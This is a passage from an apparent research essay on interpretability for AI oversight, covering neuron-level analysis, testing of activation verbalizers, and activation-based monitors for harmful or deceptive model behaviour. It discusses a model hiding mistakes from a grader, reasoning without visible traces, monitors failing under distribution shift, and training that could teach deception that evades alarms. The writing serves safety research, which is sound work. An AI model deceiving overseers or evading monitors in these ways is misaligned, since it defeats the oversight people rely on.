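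Interpretability has already had one such disagreement. Early researchers looked for meaning in individual neurons, the single units of a network. Many then switched to directions that combine neurons, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata now argues that the switch was largely a mistake. He reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret, but that ordinary improvements to the model's design raise the share to between 99 and 100 percent. If he is right about language models too, researchers could check a verbalizer's claims against neurons whose function they understand. But researchers had complete access to these networks throughout, and that access did not settle whether they should study neurons or directions.

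For verbalizers, the most useful recommendation from Vilas and colleagues is severe testing, in which researchers ask how likely a method is to show that a proposed mechanism is absent when it really is. They suggest trying methods on systems with a known design and comparing the results with those from untrained models. An untrained language model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input. If a decoder trained on those activations could also report whether a text looked like a test, its success would show how much the text and the decoder contribute when the target model understands nothing.

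Vilas and colleagues' framework also fits verbalizers less well because it works best when researchers have already defined the ability they want to explain, and auditors who use verbalizers often have not. The framework does allow for incomplete explanations, called sketches, as long as researchers treat them as a guide to further work.

### Monitors in use

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

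Auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

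Unlike an explanation, a monitor only has to detect when a model is doing something harmful, so it can use any reliable sign, whether or not the model uses the information behind it. Methods that follow the model's own units more closely can even do worse at this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

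That choice is safe only while the sign and the harmful behaviour continue to occur together. Suppose a monitor for deception learned from cases in which a model hid its mistakes from a grader, and that it mainly responds to the idea of grading. Its performance might change as follows:

| Conditions | Deceptive conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
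| The original tests | 90% | 2% | 45 |
| Work that nobody grades | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Helping teachers to mark essays | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

In the second row, the monitor misses most deception. In the third, it catches deception as often as before, but an alarm is only weak evidence of deception. The truth probes that failed on negated statements are a real example of the same weakness.

A monitor that detects a state the model uses to deceive should withstand such changes better, because that state would be present whether or not the conversation involved grading. It could still fail if further training changed how the model encodes that information. Training a model to avoid the monitor's alarms would be riskier still, since the model might learn to deceive without triggering them. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap tested methods of "unlearning", which train a model to forget dangerous knowledge,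 and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

A verbalizer may handle new topics better than a narrow classifier because it can reason about situations that were not in its training data. But if it does this by recovering the conversation from the activations and judging it, it is in effect another text monitor. It would then be least useful when a model's reasoning leaves no trace in the text, which is the situation that led Anthropic to monitor activations.

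A verbalizer adds little to a monitor that reads the transcript if both miss the same conversations. Suppose the transcript monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations and the verbalizer catches 50. If their errors are independent, the verbalizer will catch about half of the ten that the monitor missed, leaving about five. If the verbalizer catches only conversations whose text already reveals the harm, it may miss all ten. Developers can find out which case is closer by testing the verbalizer on the conversations that the transcript monitor missed, and repeating the test whenever they retrain the model.
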